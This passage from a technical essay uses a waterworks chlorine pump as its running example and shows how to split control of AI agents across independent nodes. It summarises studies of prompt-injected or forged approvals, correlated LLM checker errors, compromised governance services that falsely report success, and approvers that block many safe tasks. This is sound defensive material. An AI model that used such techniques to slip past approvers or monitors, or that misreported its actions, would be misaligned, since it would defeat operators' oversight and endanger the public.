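Adding a third node makes the system a hundred times safer if the nodes are fully independent. At a β of 10% it makes almost no difference, because the shared event disables all three. Halving β to 5% would help more than adding the third node, cutting the two-node figure from 0.108% to 0.059%. A plant with money for only one improvement should usually give its two existing nodes different administrators.

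β is hard to estimate. Under IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control systems, engineers score a design on points such as physical separation and different technology, then convert the score into a β between 0.5% and 10%. Those values are for equipment faults. Unlike a random fault, an intruder who has taken one node will look for whatever it shares with the next. At Binance, the attackers had nine days between taking over the wallet engineers' computers and using the token they found there. For attacks, the model is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a break-in will succeed.

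### Programs that fail together

A plant could try to reduce shared failures by having two teams write the policy gate separately. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption behind this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

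Six versions never failed, and the others each got more than 99% of the cases right. But in 1,255 cases, at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some students had made equivalent mistakes without any contact. In other cases, the same unusual input exposed different mistakes.

Both explanations suggest that some inputs are harder than others, and that separate teams tend to fail on the hard ones. The experiment shows that designers can't calculate the joint failure rate by multiplying the two individual rates. A second version may still help, and the students' work is a limited guide to professional software.

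Two separately written gates for the waterworks would be unlikely to share a typing error, but they could easily share a misunderstanding, such as how to treat a sensor reading that is exactly at the age limit. They would certainly share any mistake in the written policy, such as a maximum of 20 mg/L instead of 2.0. The engineers should test both gates together on boundary values and missing fields, and count the cases where both are wrong.

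### Do two copies of a model count as two approvers?

The same problem is worse with language models, because two copies of one model are identical. A prompt that gets past one copy will probably get past the other, and an attacker with access to the same model can practise on his own copy. The language models used as checkers in the door-lock study wrongly allowed 18% of forbidden requests on average. Two checkers with that error rate would both allow a forbidden request 3.2% of the time if their errors were independent, but 18% of the time if they always agreed.

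Two copies of a model should count as one approver, even though they don't always agree. Random sampling made some models in that study change their answers between runs, so requiring both copies to approve would stop some bad requests on the first attempt. But an attacker who can keep asking will eventually get both to approve by chance, so the benefit lasts only if the system limits repeated requests.

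Two different models are better than two copies of the same one, but research suggests that different models still tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger, more accurate models also made very similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

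*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It also found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, so a checker based on the same model as the agent may be too lenient with it. These results are a good reason not to assume that β is zero for approvers, but they don't supply its value, because they come from test questions and grading, not from decisions on dangerous commands.

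In Kodathala and colleagues' test of approvers, all 15 models approved the email with a secret blind copy. Models relying on the agent's descriptions missed about 70% of the study's attacks. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have missed any given attack only about 0.5% of the time. We can't measure the correlation from one example, especially since the researchers may have picked it for being striking, but it does show where the shared failure came from. Every model had read the same misleading description, and an accurate account of the command exposed the attack when adding 14 models had not.

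The three models that Jing restrained only with a prompt came from different companies. If they all faced the same 59 disguised attacks, at least 50 got past all three, no matter how independent the models' errors were. An approver that misses nine attacks in ten therefore adds little protection, even when paired with a completely different approver.

Before counting two models as two approvers, designers should run both on the same set of attacks and measure how often both are wrong on the same attack. They should use that measured rate instead of multiplying the two models' separate error rates. The models should also get their evidence by different routes, unlike Bybit's signers, who shared one. For the waterworks, a policy gate and a person make a better pair than any two models, because few attacks work on both.

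### What nodes may still share

Separate keys and programs can still sit on the same computer. A container offers little separation, since the operating system underneath can reach everything inside it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger arrangement for a single machine. The agent runs in one virtual machine, and the supervisor that checks its requests and holds its credentials runs in another. The processor isolates them from each other and from the computer's own operating system. Even an agent that takes over its whole virtual machine has to send every file and network request through the supervisor, and it can't read the credentials.

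The two virtual machines still depend on the same processor and firmware, so a flaw there could expose both. The host operating system can also delay or stop either one. In the prototype, the isolation cut network speed between the two by 51% to 70%, although Abdollahi and colleagues expect little effect on typical agent tasks. This setup is a good way to isolate an agent from its supervisor on a laptop. The observer and the approver at the waterworks send only a few short messages a minute, so two small separate computers are simpler and share less.

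The following checklist covers the parts that supposedly independent nodes most often share.

| Shared part | What one compromise or mistake can do | What to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | One stolen login gives control of the observer and the approver | Give each node its own administrator, with no account that works on both |
| Identity provider, the service that manages staff logins | An attacker resets two administrators' passwords and logs in as both | Keep at least one node off the company login and use a hardware key there |
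| Deployment pipeline, the system that installs software | One token installs altered software on every node | Use separate pipelines and tokens, and keep the tokens off engineers' computers |
| Host | One flaw in the operating system exposes every role on the machine | Use separate computers, or at least hardware-isolated virtual machines |
| Library | One bug in the code that checks signatures makes the executor and the pump accept the same forgery | Use a different library in the pump controller |
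| Model | One persuasive sentence gets past the agent and its checker | Use a policy gate or a person, or a different model with its own evidence |
| Clock | One false time signal makes old readings and expired approvals look fresh everywhere | Use separate time sources, and random numbers with a timer at the pump |

Even a careful design can fail to protect one of these. *Agent Authenticator*, for example, lets a company's identity provider revoke agents' keys automatically, but its threat model assumes that nobody has compromised the identity provider.

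An operator fills in the checklist by naming the actual person, product or machine for each node in each row. If the same name appears for two nodes, they share a trust domain. At the waterworks, the observer, the approver and the pump controller might be three computers from three manufacturers, yet one IT administrator may log in to all of them through one company account. A utility with only one IT person can't fix every row, but it can take the pump controller off the company login and give its password to the control engineer. Someone who steals the administrator's account then still can't change the pump's software or keys.

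## Deciding what happens when a node fails

Each computer the waterworks adds to separate the roles is another that can fail. If the observer, the approver or the executor is down, the plant can't change the dose. Designers therefore have to decide how many nodes an action needs and what the device should do when too few respond.

### What a split costs in uptime

Suppose each node works 99.9% of the time and the nodes fail independently. A single node is then down for about 9 hours a year. An action that needs all three nodes is possible only when all three are up:

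0.999³ ≈ 99.7%

That means about 26 hours of outage a year. Each further node that has to respond adds almost 9 hours.

The plant can reduce this by accepting signatures from any two of three approvers. Approval then fails only when at least two are down at once, about 0.0003% of the time. The action still needs the observer and the executor, so the total outage is about 17.5 hours.

The choice of group also changes the attacker's chances. If each approver has a 1% chance of compromise, the chance that at least two of three fall is:

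3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

| Signatures needed | Chance that an attacker can sign a false approval | Outage per year, all roles |
|---|---|---|
| The only approver | 1% | 26 hours |
| Either of 2 | 2% | 17.5 hours |
| Both of 2 | 0.01% | 35 hours |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 17.5 hours |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 17.5 hours |

Requiring any two of three approvers, instead of both of two, triples the attacker's chances but halves the outage. More approvers won't shorten the outage further, because the remaining 17.5 hours come from the observer and the executor. The plant can safely add a spare executor in design B, where the pump checks the signatures itself, but in design A each spare gives an attacker another machine from which to set the dose alone.

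These figures are optimistic because nodes often fail from a shared cause, as with the compromises modeled by the beta factor. For example, one power cut can take down every approver in a building.

### When refusing is dangerous

A system *fails closed* if it refuses an action when a check can't finish, and *fails open* if it allows the action. Failing closed suits most dose increases, since the pump stays at its current dose, but sometimes refusing an action does more harm than wrongly approving it.

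On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that videos showed cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others.

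Many cars waiting for confirmation at once can block traffic across a city, even though a single car waiting on a quiet street does little harm. The power cut also caused the extra requests, so an approval service that copes on an average day may fail when it is most needed. Waymo is now giving its cars more information about outages so they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

A crashed check can also stop everything that depends on it. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on an outage that June. A policy record with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the program that checks requests to Google's cloud services. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty part within 40. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs overloaded their database.

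Google decided that the check should fail open in future. This is reasonable for the faulty part, which enforced quotas, since the worst result is that some customers use more than their share. Failing open would be a mistake for the waterworks' policy gate, because an attacker could get any dose approved by crashing it.

A node that can't load a new configuration can also keep using the last one that worked, rather than failing open or closed. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) calls this "fail stale". The company, which carries traffic for many websites, adopted it where possible after faulty configuration changes led to two outages. Where it isn't possible, engineers choose between open and closed case by case. If the waterworks' gate can't read a new policy file, it could likewise keep the old one, but only for a short time, because the new policy may have lowered the maximum dose.

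### Make stopping easier than starting

A *safe state* is a condition the equipment can stay in while nobody controls it. In this example, the safe state is a steady chlorine dose of 1.0 mg/L, because switching off the pump alone would let untreated water reach customers. If the pump itself is faulty, the operator stops it and shuts the outlet valve, and the town uses water from its storage tank.

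Moves to a safe state should need fewer approvals than other actions:

| Action | Who must agree | If someone doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the dose | Observer and approver | Keep the current dose |
| Raise the maximum dose | Two people | Keep the old maximum |
| Return to 1.0 mg/L | Observer, approver or operator | Any one of them is enough |
| Stop the pump and shut the outlet | One operator | Any operator on duty can do it |
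| Restart after a stop | Observer, approver and an operator at the pump | Stay stopped |

If any of three parties can order the return to 1.0, and each is available 99.9% of the time, all three are unavailable only a billionth of the time. However, an attacker also needs to compromise only one of them. If each has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Designers should therefore choose a safe state that the plant can tolerate for as long as an attacker might keep it there. The plant can tolerate a steady dose for that long, but it can tolerate a shut outlet only until the tank runs dry, so only an operator should be able to order the outlet shut.

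### Limits for working offline

A water treatment plant has to keep running even if it loses its network for a day. The approver can prepare for this by signing a limited permission in advance. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual book without measurements, similarly requires every autonomous action to carry either a token for that action or a "capability envelope".

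The waterworks' advance permission could have these terms:

- It takes effect when the pump controller has received no valid message from the approver for ten minutes.
- The dose may vary between 0.9 and 1.2 mg/L, by at most 0.1 per hour.
- Every change needs a fresh signed reading from the observer, which is on the same site.
- After 12 hours offline in any week, the pump returns to 1.0 mg/L and sounds an alarm.

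An attacker can start this mode by cutting a cable, so the engineers should choose limits that are acceptable even during an attack. The pump also has to add up the offline hours across outages, or an attacker could reconnect the network for a minute and start another 12 hours.

A longer time limit on the permission lets the plant keep running through longer repairs, but it also leaves a bad permission in force for longer, because the engineers can't withdraw it while the pump is offline.

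### Emergency overrides

Some emergencies require action outside the limits agreed in advance. If contaminated water enters the plant while the approver is down, the operators may need a dose of 2.5 mg/L immediately. Many organisations have a "break glass" procedure that gives certain people extra powers in such cases.

The procedure must not depend on the systems that have failed. In both of its outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs. Some customers couldn't log in to change their settings either, because the login page used a Cloudflare service that was down. Only a handful of employees had emergency access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup authorisation for 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff.

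Emergency access also attracts attackers. Oracle describes an emergency key that takes three people to use. One manages the computer that stores it, and the other two each know one of the two passwords. They replace the key after each use. This makes misuse difficult, but all three people have to be reachable. If each answers the phone on 90% of nights, all three answer on only 73%. If any two of five people were enough, at least two would answer on 99.95% of nights.

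Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends reserving emergency accounts for last resort and closely monitoring whoever can use them. The waterworks could apply this as follows:

1. The override is a panel at the pump and needs no network or company login.
2. Any two of five named people can open it with their own physical keys.
3. It allows up to 3.0 mg/L for one hour, and the interlock stays at 4.0.
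4. Opening it breaks a numbered seal and sets off an alarm in the control room.
5. A manager who wasn't involved reviews each use and replaces the seal.
6. Staff practise the procedure twice a year.

Even with these controls, staff will use the override if the normal route is slow or often refuses sensible requests. The strictest version of Jing's system refused about one in nine harmless tasks, and at that rate plant staff would soon look for a way around the gate. When a review finds that an override was unnecessary, the engineers should find out why the normal route didn't work and fix it.

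### Nodes that crash and nodes that lie

Requiring approval from any two of three approvers protects against one crashed or one compromised approver, but it can fail if one approver is compromised and another is out of date. Suppose an attacker controls approver C, and the engineers lower the maximum dose from 2.0 to 1.2 mg/L while approver B is offline. Approvers A and C confirm the change, and the engineers accept two confirmations out of three. When B returns, it still has the old limit, so B and C can together approve a dose of 1.4 mg/L.

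The groups {A, C} and {B, C} have only C in common. If C were honest, it would have the new limit on record and reject anything that contradicted it. A group needs 2*f* + 1 nodes to tolerate *f* crashes because any two majorities share at least one node, and a node that can only crash never contradicts what it accepted earlier.

Computer scientists call a node *Byzantine* if it may do anything, including telling different nodes different things. To tolerate *f* such nodes, any two groups that make decisions must share at least one honest node. In a group of *n* nodes, *f* may never answer, so a decision can wait for only *n* − *f* of them. Two sets of that size share at least

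2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f*

nodes. Up to *f* of these may lie, so an honest one is certain only if *n* − 2*f* is greater than *f*. The smallest group that satisfies this has 3*f* + 1 nodes.

The attack on the waterworks fails if there are four approvers and three must sign. Three approvers confirm the lower limit, and any later approval also needs three. The two groups share at least two approvers, and at most one of those is lying, so the other refuses 1.4 mg/L. By the same arithmetic, the plant needs four chlorine sensors to keep working when one is silent and another reports false values.

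In a plant with one pump, the pump controller can store the number of the current policy and reject approvals made under an older one, so the approvers don't have to agree among themselves. A service that keeps its records on several machines usually can't avoid the need for agreement this way.

### A compromised governance service

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studies the Provider, the central service in a system called SAGA. SAGA lets people decide which other agents may contact theirs. The Provider registers users and agents and checks each contact request against the owner's policy. If the policy allows contact, the Provider issues a one-time key that the two agents use to start a session. SAGA's suggested setup runs the Provider on several machines with Raft, a protocol that tolerates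 crashes but not false messages from the machines running it.

The researchers carried out 16 attacks from compromised parts of the Provider. The attacks kept users from registering, admitted users without an identity check, stole personal data, blocked changes to agents, allowed forbidden contacts and prevented permitted ones. In one, an owner asked the Provider to revoke an agent, and the Provider ignored the request but reported success. In another, the Provider gave a malicious agent all of its target's one-time keys, which the agent could use to start later sessions without asking again and would keep even after the Provider was repaired.

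Laws and colleagues then compared four defences.

| Defence | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine replication | 3*f* + 1 copies must agree on each operation | Throughput falls to about 1% of the original |
| Monitoring | A trusted program compares requests and replies with the database | Throughput falls to about 95% |
| Auditing | Users send test requests with known correct answers | Throughput falls to about 85% |
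| Hybrid | Replication protects the most sensitive agents and monitoring covers the rest | Average delay roughly doubles |

Only replication prevents a false decision. Monitoring and auditing detect one afterwards. None of the four approaches stops a compromised machine from leaking data it can read.

The 1% figure comes from one database on a single test computer, so other implementations may do better. It also matters less than it seems for a small plant like the waterworks, which changes its dose a few times a day and could easily wait. With agents and servers spread across continents, replication raised the Provider's share of the delay from 0.32 to 2.45 seconds, while the language models took 8 to 34 seconds to run. The hybrid's average also includes agents under full replication, which still wait as long as before.

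Monitoring caught every attack in the test. It raised an alarm if a request did not reach the database within 100 milliseconds. That delay is short enough for a chlorine dose, which an operator can correct before it does much harm, but too long for a valve that releases something dangerous as soon as it opens.

The speed of auditing depends on how often the attacker interferes. If auditors send *m* test requests every δ seconds, the attacker corrupts a share α of all requests, and a test detects a corrupted request with probability *q*, the average time to detection is:

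δ / (1 − (1 − α*q*)^*m*)

If auditors run four tests every 15 seconds and the tests never miss corruption, an attacker who corrupts 30% of requests is caught after about 20 seconds on average, and one who corrupts 1% after more than six minutes. The formula holds only if the attacker treats auditors like everyone else. An attacker who targets a single victim may never corrupt another user's test requests, so people with sensitive agents should run their own audits.

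### Pulling out the hardware key

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that can also stop work already in progress. It supervises simulations that AI agents start on supercomputers. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the software and its hardware key.

Each process of a simulation has a supervisor program that regularly sends a group of coordinators a message signed by a hardware key. The coordinators reply with a lease that lasts only a few seconds. The supervisor pauses the process if the lease runs out and kills it if the key reports tampering or disappears.

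The coordinators use Byzantine agreement. The table shows how many can fail in groups of different sizes.

| Coordinators | Signatures needed | Can lie without causing conflicting decisions | Can be down without stopping the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Groups of two or three need every signature, so one broken machine stops all decisions. In an early run, the system added a third coordinator that wasn't ready, and all decisions stopped until that coordinator came online.

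The simulation carried on when Metere shut down one of its four coordinators. When he shut down two, all 16 processes paused 3.2 seconds later, as their six-second leases ran out. In a similar test with ten-second leases, the pause came after almost 8 seconds. The group also stopped when two coordinators refused to cooperate with the others. Their refusal left no evidence that would justify removing them, so the system had to wait for a person. An attacker who controls two of the four coordinators can therefore stop all work, though they can't authorise false work.

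In another test, Metere disconnected the one hardware key that served all 16 processes. The supervisors killed every process, the first after 293 milliseconds. In earlier runs, the first kill came after 285 milliseconds and 1.2 seconds. The software checks the key about once a second, so the delay depends partly on when the key disappears. The coordinators didn't remove the processes from their list until 12.9 seconds after the first kill, because the key couldn't sign a report of its removal once it was disconnected. Everything ran on one computer, and a real network would add delays.

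Whether such delays are acceptable depends on the device. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 4 metres in 293 milliseconds, 18 metres in 1.2 seconds and almost 120 metres in 8 seconds. At the waterworks, even an 8-second delay makes no practical difference to the dose.

Stopping a program also doesn't necessarily stop a machine. A paused simulation stays as it was, but a pump keeps running at its last setting, and a robot arm may drop what it is holding. The device therefore needs its own timer that moves it to a safe state when valid messages stop arriving. The timer's limit plus the time the device takes to reach that state must be shorter than the time the device would take to cause harm. The timer also protects against an attacker who takes over the computer and switches off the supervisor, an attack Metere acknowledges is possible.

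Metere's supervisors resume the processes automatically once the leases return. A machine that can injure people shouldn't resume automatically, because someone may have reached inside to find out why it stopped. It should stay in the safe state until a person has checked it and the approver has signed a new approval.

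## Testing a split by compromising each node

Metere's tests showed what happens when a node disappears, but an attacker is more likely to keep the node running and use it. To test for that, the plant gives a tester full control of one node, including its key, and checks whether the other nodes still prevent harm. The tester doesn't have to break in first, because the test measures what an attacker would gain by breaking in. The defects in Jing's system showed that a design review can't replace this test.

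### The procedure

At the waterworks, a test could run as follows.

1. Build a copy of the system around a spare pump that moves water between two tanks, with keys that work only there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends fake credentials and targets, with monitoring from outside the test network.
2. Before the tester starts, write down what should remain impossible with each node compromised.
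3. Switch off the checks and confirm that the tester's commands can move the pump. Otherwise a later refusal may only mean that a command had the wrong format.
4. Switch the checks back on. Give the tester one node's administrator login, source code and private key. If the key can't leave its chip, let the tester sign with it there.
5. Let the tester try every route from the coalition analysis, including updates, key replacement, recovery and the service port.
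6. Measure the dose with an instrument that no node in the test controls, since a compromised executor can log a false one.
7. Send legitimate requests as well, and count how many the system refuses.
8. Rebuild the node, replace its keys and repeat the test with the next node, then with pairs.

The predictions below are for design B with three observers and an interlock separate from the pump controller. The dose is 1.0 mg/L and the true residual is 0.9, so no increase is justified. The tester controls the agent throughout.

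| Tester also controls | Should remain impossible | Should be possible |
|---|---|---|
| No other node | Any increase | Flooding the approver with proposals |
| One observer | Any increase | Sending false readings, or none |
| Approver | Any increase | Refusing every request |
| Executor | Any increase | Blocking every command |
| Pump controller | A dose above 4.0 | Any dose up to 4.0 |
| Approver and one observer | Any increase | Refusing every request |
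| Two observers | A dose above 2.0 | A needless increase to 2.0 |
| Two observers and the approver | A dose above 4.0 | Any dose up to 4.0 |

The last column needs testing too. If a tester who has compromised two observers and the approver can't reach 4.0, either the analysis missed a barrier or the test isn't working.

The six nodes other than the agent form 15 pairs, but only seven kinds of pair, because the three observers are alike. A plant that can't test all seven should start with pairs that should need one more compromised node to succeed, such as the approver and one observer. If that pair can raise the dose, the pump isn't comparing the three readings.

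The results also depend on the conditions, so the tester should repeat the attempts with a true residual of 0.6, when genuine low readings are available. The tester should then repeat them with the network cut, when the pump's offline permission applies.

Ma and Schmid published predictions of this kind for their own system. They expect that a compromised agent would break none of the system's guarantees, but that a compromised gateway could reveal protected data and misdescribe a request before anyone approves it. Writing predictions down early makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as out of scope.

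Switching off one check at a time shows which checks prevent harm that the others would miss. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang, who founded a security company, did this with 128 combinations of fault and task. When they left open a route that bypassed the final check, 24 of the combinations caused harm again. Removing a rule against widening permissions made no difference, because other checks stopped the same attacks. They also recommend testing which effects an agent can produce rather than which tools it can call. Blocking an agent's email tool doesn't prevent a leak if the agent can send the same data through a browser.

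### Measuring the decision and the effect

An attack can fool a reviewer without moving the device, so a test should count fooled reviewers and device movements separately. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, gave five small language models ordinary tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the material. Each time a model requested an action, the test program saved the request and submitted identical copies under different credentials, resetting the data before each one. If the model had been run again for each credential, it might have made a different request, which would have mixed the effect of the request with the effect of the credential.

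The models made 2,054 requests for actions outside their task. With a broad credential, 1,649 of these requests succeeded and 405 failed. With credentials limited to the task, none succeeded, and no permitted request failed authorisation. The limits therefore prevented 1,649 harmful actions. The researcher chose the limits by hand, so the result shows how well they worked once they had been set correctly.

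It took separate counts of the models' decisions and of harmful actions to show that the models had followed the attacker but that their limited credentials had reduced the harm. At the waterworks, the test report should likewise list separately how often the approver signed something it should have refused and how often the dose changed.

### A test with a compromised reviewer

Safin and colleagues tested a pipeline of four agents this way. A Supervisor passed each task to a Researcher, which gathered information, then to a Validator, which reviewed the proposed action, and finally to an Executor, which could change a database of emails. The Supervisor was ordinary software, while the Researcher and the Validator used the language model Gemma 4 31B.

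There were 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, covering 13 types of action. The researchers ran each condition three times with different random seeds, giving 180 trials. They tested two attacks:

- *Memory poisoning*: the attacker replaces the Validator with a program that forges an approval for every task. It also has the secret for signing approvals.
- *Agent hijacking*: the Validator is honest, but the Researcher retrieves a document claiming that someone has already approved the action.

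The defence was an authorisation layer in front of the database. It required a signed token valid for one task and one use, and checked the action against a separate policy.

Two metrics kept the reviewer's failure apart from the system's failure. The *Judgment Bypass Rate* is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack skipped or overcame the Validator's review:

Judgment Bypass Rate = unsafe tasks with a bypassed review / unsafe tasks attacked

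The *Unsafe Action Rate* is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out:

Unsafe Action Rate = unsafe tasks executed / all unsafe tasks

| Attack | Authorisation layer | Judgment Bypass Rate | Unsafe Action Rate | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
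| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

Every forged approval led to the action with the layer off, but no unsafe action ran with it on, even though the Validator was just as compromised. The 100% bypass rate confirms that the researchers gave the attacker control of the Validator. It isn't a finding about the model, because the attack replaced the model altogether.

The hijacking rows show why a test needs a run without the defence. No unsafe action ran with the layer on or off, because the Validator noticed the false claim and refused, so the result can't be attributed to the layer. Nor can the drop in blocked safe tasks from 59.3% to 49.1%, since the layer can only refuse actions and the difference is within the variation between runs.

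When the researchers tested the two parts of the layer separately, the policy alone gave as much protection as the full layer, and the token alone gave none because the attacker had the signing secret. This comparison used a single seed and didn't include an attacker without the secret, against whom the token should help.

Design A at the waterworks resembles the version with only a token, while design B adds an independent check.

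In the main experiment, the researchers derived the policy from the same labels they used to mark each task as safe or unsafe. Its perfect score therefore shows that the Executor enforced the policy, but not that the policy could recognise danger. To test that, the researchers wrote a second policy that listed the resources each type of action could use and had no access to the labels. It agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks and again let no unsafe action through. This is better evidence, but the same group wrote the tasks and both policies, so they may share blind spots.

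False approvals in documents also led the honest Validator to block 53 of 108 safe tasks (49.1%). The researchers added another model call, the Observer, to remove such claims before the Validator read them. Unlike the observer at the waterworks, it reads text rather than a sensor. With the Observer in place, the Validator blocked 8 of the safe tasks (7.4%).

The Judgment Bypass Rate rose from 0% to 4.2% (three of 72 unsafe tasks). The researchers think that without the obvious warning sign, the Validator judged each task on its merits and sometimes got it wrong. The authorisation layer stopped all three actions. A change that makes a reviewer more useful can therefore make it easier to bypass, which is acceptable only if another check remains.

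The study used one model, one software framework and 60 tasks. The false approvals were conspicuous, so a subtler attacker might fool both the Observer and the Validator more often. The proportion of safe tasks blocked, 49.1%, varied widely between seeds (95% confidence interval 28% to 70%). Most importantly, the study never compromised the Executor or the policy, and a full test would do so.

### Records that outsiders can check

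After an incident, a regulator or insurer may want to know whether the split worked during it. They can't rerun the incident, so they need records that the plant couldn't have altered.

In a hash-chained log, the hash stored with each entry also covers the previous hash:

*L*ᵢ = H(*L*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, and ‖ means joining two texts. If someone changes last Tuesday's dose in the log from 3.9 to 1.4, every hash from that entry on stops matching. But whoever keeps the log can recalculate all the hashes or replace the whole log. *AuthGuard-R* therefore regularly signs the latest hash or deposits it with a separate service. An attacker can still rewrite any entries made since the last deposit. The waterworks changes its dose only a few times a day, so it can deposit the latest hash after every change.

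The separate service has to be outside the plant's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log in the operator's trust domain still requires outsiders to trust the operator. In Airlock, Abdollahi and colleagues anchor records of the agent's file and network access in a ledger outside the device, so the earlier records survive if an attacker takes over the supervisor.

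An unaltered log can still be incomplete, because some events may never have been recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging what agents do, explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in logs. A hash chain that the agent's software kept of its own activity detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

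Zhao also gives a hypothetical example of a firm that says a person approves every external email with an attachment. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three such emails, but the mail gateway recorded four. If the record of approvals is complete, one email without an approval is enough to disprove the firm's claim. Supporting the claim is much harder, because it requires evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email, such as a log the agent doesn't write. An auditor at the waterworks should likewise check that every dose change the pump recorded has a matching approval in the approver's log.

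Designers can also make it harder to act without leaving a record. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, prove that a log is complete if only the executor can make changes, the executor waits for the recorder's signed acknowledgement before each change, and the recorder's key is safe. Their checker rejected every bypass and altered log in 10,000 trials of each, as its rules guarantee. But a compromised executor can skip the wait, so the pump itself should require the acknowledgement.

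The pump controller can also sign a receipt for each change. *Notarized Agents* applies this idea to online services, which encrypt each signed receipt for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. Independent witnesses sign the state of the log, so its operator can't quietly remove an entry. Each receipt is less than half a kilobyte and takes about half a millisecond of computing time.

A thief who steals the service's key can backdate a false receipt. The owner therefore checks when the log added each receipt and rejects any added after the service revoked the key. Under *PCM*, a receiver instead rejects everything the leaked key ever signed, so honest senders have to ask again.

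Receipts can also miss actions. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. The log's operator could also withhold some, returning ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would pass verification. Services have to choose to issue receipts, and in May 2026 none had adopted the design.

### When both ends are compromised

Suppose company A's agent passes a task to company B's agent, which then does something harmful. Investigators need to know whether A delegated the task. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) compares ways to record this. If only B signs the record, a thief with B's key can name A as the source of any task. Requiring both companies to sign means the thief also needs A's key.

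In a test with 30 tasks, all records with two signatures passed verification, and the checker rejected a claim signed only with B's key. A task took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without any records. A has to be online to sign, or the delegation fails. An attacker with both keys can forge the record under every design compared.

Other records fail in similar ways when an attacker controls both ends of an exchange, such as the executor and the pump controller.

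| Record | What it normally shows | What it fails to show if both ends are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt from the pump controller | Which dose the controller reported setting | Whether the pump delivered that dose, or changed it with no receipt |
| Hash-chained log with outside deposits | Whether anyone altered an entry after the deposit | Whether the entry was true, or whether one is missing |
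| Log with independent witnesses | Whether the log's operator rewrote its history | What happened at the pump, which the witnesses didn't see |
| Delegation signed by both parties | Whether both keys approved the handover | Whether the parties or a thief used the keys |

Investigators then need evidence from outside the exchange. Suppose the waterworks treats 5 million litres a day. A dose of 1.4 mg/L uses 7 kilograms of chlorine a day, and a dose of 3.9 mg/L uses 19.5 kilograms. Someone who weighs the chlorine tank can notice the difference even if every signed record shows 1.4 mg/L.

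### What a reviewer should ask for

Some designs show components as separate even though one can tamper with another. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) acknowledges that, in its reference system, a malicious add-on running in the same process could call internal functions and change shared data. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends that a monitored agent have no power over the monitor's settings, credentials or stored evidence. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) requires approvals for high-stakes actions to use a channel that the agent can neither read nor write. All four agent platforms it examined put the approval inside the agent's working context.

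A reviewer should first make each claim specific enough to check. "A person approves every increase" could become "an engineer signed every increase on pump 1 in March before it was made, under policy version 12". The table lists what to ask for next.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | Sign that the separation exists only in name |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't act alone | A test with the agent's machine handed over and the effect measured at the device | The agent and the gate run in one process, or the agent's machine stores a write credential |
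| The observer is independent | A list of everyone who can change its settings, keys and stored readings | The agent or the executor can edit any of them |
| A person approves each action | Approvals that name the exact action, sent through a channel the agent can't reach | The approval is a button in the agent's own chat window |
| Each role has its own key | A list of keys with the purpose, the holder and the person who enrolled each one | One key signs readings, approvals and log entries |
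| Two approvers have to agree | The administrator, login system and source of evidence for each approver | One person can reset both logins, or both approvers rely on the same screen |
| A stolen signing key isn't enough | A test in which the attacker has the key | The device carries out anything with a valid signature |
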